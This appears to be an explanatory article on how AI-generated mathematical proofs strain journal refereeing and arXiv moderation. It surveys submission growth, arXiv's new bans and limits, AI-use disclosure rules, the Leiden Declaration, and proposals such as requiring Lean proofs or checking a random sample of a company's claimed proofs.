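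First Proof's referees worked quickly because the organizers paid them and put them in one building. Journals usually pay referees nothing and wait much longer. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, cites the American Mathematical Society's 2025 figures for the median time from submission to acceptance, which was 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics*, 14.4 at *Analysis & PDE*, 16.4 at *Algebra & Number Theory* and 17.0 at *Annals of Applied Probability*. According to Goldman, many referees set a paper aside for months or even years, then skim the introduction and write a hasty report. So journals already had a long queue before AI made it easy to write more papers.

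Lauren Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Gilbert recounts that the people who wrote First Proof's problems debated whether they should be paid. Mathematicians usually do such work for free, but here it produces data valuable to AI companies.

Mohammed Abouzaid said that some of the June systems ran up almost $1,000 in charges on a problem and still got the wrong answer. For a major result, though, the experts' time may be worth more than the charges for generating the proof. A reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter quotes Melanie Matchett Wood, who believes that the experts who studied OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent similar time looking for one. Nobody can test this, and mathematicians had failed to find one for 80 years.

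A correct proof may also need a lot of work before other people can use it. Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) describes how he checked the proof and then spent three weeks with his advisor refining it until the main idea was clear. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish first. Mathematicians get credit for being first and very little for writing well, so they have an incentive to skip this refinement and leave the work to readers.

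### More papers for the same referees

Mathematicians post most new papers on arXiv, a website for preprints, which are papers that a journal has usually not refereed yet. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions roughly doubled in the first eight years and roughly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

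These totals cover every subject. Craven (2026) reports in *Where will all the papers go?* that mathematics submissions rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. Two months of one year are weak evidence of a trend, but Harlev reports that submissions in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics, have almost doubled since 2025.

The figures do not show how many of the papers are wrong. Harlev does not know whether the growth comes from bad papers or from people solving problems faster. By June, journal editors were complaining about plausible AI proofs with hard-to-find errors, according to a New York Times passage in Currier (2026), *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution*.

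One attempt to measure errors had more favorable results. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for counterexamples, as he describes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The model reported a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026. It reported one in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026, when over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI.

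That 1.5% is two papers. At the earlier rate, it would have been about eight. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments, in which case the newer papers may be no better. The search also could not detect an invalid proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample.

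Even if all new papers were correct, journals would still need people to read them. David Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, estimates that he could produce two papers a day on minor but useful questions in his field, and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. He doubts that journals can handle even a 50% increase in submissions.

More authors do not automatically mean more referees. Editors tend to choose people they know or people who have published in the area. Craven expects them to avoid anyone who seems to be mass-producing AI papers, so the requests will go to the same experts as before. Refereeing also depends on mathematicians reviewing other people's papers in return for reviews of their own. If each paper needs two reports, an author of two papers a year can write four reports in return. Someone who submits two papers a month would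 have to write 48 a year, and editors might not want that person's reports.

Kevin Buzzard told RMF24, in *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, that it has become impossible to look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the best ones. He added that AI is sometimes very bad at explaining things to people, which is a problem even when a paper is correct.

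### What arXiv requires

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, but it has tightened its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) reports:

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | No review articles or position papers in computer science |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address used to be enough |
| May 2026 | A one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output |
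| October 2026 | At most two submissions per person per month |

The ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", in the words of arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted by CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that do not exist and leftover chatbot comments, such as an offer to make further changes. Maruccia reports that moderators must confirm the evidence and that authors can appeal. After the one-year ban, authors must publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return to arXiv.

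Critics point out that the ban covers every listed author. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* argues that this is harsh for a large collaboration in which one person added a fake reference, and that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for illogical arguments or poor evidence. arXiv responds that anyone who signs a paper takes responsibility for all of it. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner, welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, saying that science has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them.

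The ban is likely to catch careless authors more often than invalid proofs. Confusing "almost every" with "every", as in the solution from First Proof's June round, would not have triggered it, since a person could have made the same mistake. An author who deletes the chatbot's comments and checks that the references exist can still post a proof with a false lemma.

The monthly limit does not depend on a paper's quality or length, so a five-page note counts the same as a 200-page manuscript. It covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, as theHigherGeometer (2026) summarized on Mastodon. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. It is meant to share out the moderators' time, because a small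 proportion of authors were using much of it and delaying other people's papers by days or weeks.

### Disclosure and responsibility

Journals put the responsibility on authors too. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require a declaration of AI use with every manuscript. If AI contributed an idea or a proof, the authors must describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. This helps a referee more than a general statement that the authors used AI, because it identifies the passages that may need to be read most skeptically.

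The London Mathematical Society's journals require authors who use AI to name the tool and explain how they used it. The rule covers using AI to generate ideas, do calculations, improve the language, and construct or verify proofs, so a referee learns whether an author's confidence in a proof comes partly from an AI check.

The broadest set of recommendations is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference at Leiden University and appeared on June 2. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It is not binding. Its main recommendations on checking proofs are these:

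- Authors should disclose their tools, give precise references, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".
- Human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the results and the accuracy of the citations.
- Reviewers should follow the publisher's rules on AI, be open about how they used it, and take responsibility for any significant recommendation.
- Mathematical organizations should set standards that address the risks of AI, for example by requiring a human description of the central arguments.
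- Mathematicians should continue to publish in peer-reviewed outlets, which press releases and blog posts cannot replace.

The last recommendation responds to companies that announce results without a paper or the other information that specialists need to evaluate them.

Reviewers' disclosure of AI use matters because some of them now trust AI more than themselves. Goldman, a research director at the French research agency CNRS, writes that he trusts an AI audit more than a human one, including his own. He no longer plans to spend hours checking papers, particularly for journals that forbid him to use AI. An editor who receives a favorable report needs to know whether the referee read the proof without AI, read it with AI's help, or checked and adopted an AI-written report. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a separate label for each case. When the record is unclear, they leave the review unlabeled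 rather than assume that a reviewer who disclosed nothing used no AI.

None of these rules makes an author competent to check a proof. Authors could always accept full responsibility in good faith and be wrong, but those who wrote their own proofs had at least thought through the argument once. An author using AI can now sign a declaration without having done so.

### Who should check first

One proposal is to require a Lean proof before anyone has to read an AI-written argument. The referee could then concentrate on whether the formal statement is right, whether the result is interesting and whether the authors have credited earlier work. But Mathlib still lacks the necessary definitions in many fields, so a strict rule would keep valid proofs in those fields out of journals. The Leiden Declaration's wording, "where feasible and appropriate", leaves room for exceptions. Editors could reasonably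 demand a Lean proof when Mathlib already covers the subject, since formalizing takes much less work with AI.

Another option is to require an author who understands the proof and vouches for it. That author would check the proof before the referee does and could answer the referee's questions. But this rule would exclude some valid results, since neither Liam Price nor Levent Alpöge fully understood the proofs they released. Authors without the training to check a proof could find collaborators who can, as Price did. Asking an author to explain the central argument is a fair test of understanding, provided that AI did not write the explanation.

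Proofs without such an author could go somewhere other than a journal. A site called Hexagon collects "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that mathematicians have yet to verify and understand. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians can discuss, correct and eventually validate AI proofs. Trombetti also wants to record the AI system's contribution separately from that of the person who chose the problem and guided the search. These sites would take pressure off journals but would not provide more readers. Thomas Bloom's complaint about 200-page papers that no human will read would apply there too.

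Companies could help readers decide what to trust by publishing their failed attempts, because nobody can calculate an error rate without them. First Proof's organizers disclosed the failures from their own trials in February. Models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American.

However, somebody has to find out which attempts failed. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the systems in that round solved perhaps eight problems between them but "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Asking specialists to read all of it would worsen the shortage.

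Checking a random sample of a system's proofs would be enough to estimate its error rate. Suppose a company listed every proof that its system had claimed, and specialists checked 100 chosen at random. If 20 were invalid, the error rate for the whole list would probably be between 13% and 29%. At the pace of First Proof's October meeting, the checking would take about 130 days of specialists' time, which a large AI company could easily pay for. Companies have little commercial reason to volunteer, so journals or prize committees might have to require it.

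The remaining option is to leave refereeing as it is. Existing methods worked for the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. *After Leiden* (CMS Notes, 2026) reports that Timothy Gowers said he would recommend it to the *Annals* without hesitation. But that proof attracted nine expert readers because it was short and the result was famous, and a proof of a minor lemma may not attract any.

Supporters of ordinary refereeing can reply that reducing the number of papers would solve the problem without changing how referees judge them. Harlev wants journals and hiring committees to state which kinds of work they still value and to reward that work instead of the number of problems solved. Craven questions why AI companies' results need to go to journals, since a company does not need publications to get a job. These changes would address the reason so many papers are submitted, but hiring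 and promotion habits change slowly. Goldman notes that committees still rely heavily on publications despite years of official advice against it.

Gehrunger's suggestion that authors run an AI check before posting a paper requires no new institution. In replies to his post on Proofs and Prompts, two readers argued that mathematicians should not use AI companies' products at all, because of the harm the companies do to society and their treatment of mathematicians. Authors who share that view could ask a colleague to read the paper instead. For everyone else, checking before posting takes the least work of the available options, because an author who finds an error can fix it or withhold the paper before it takes up a moderator's or referee's time.
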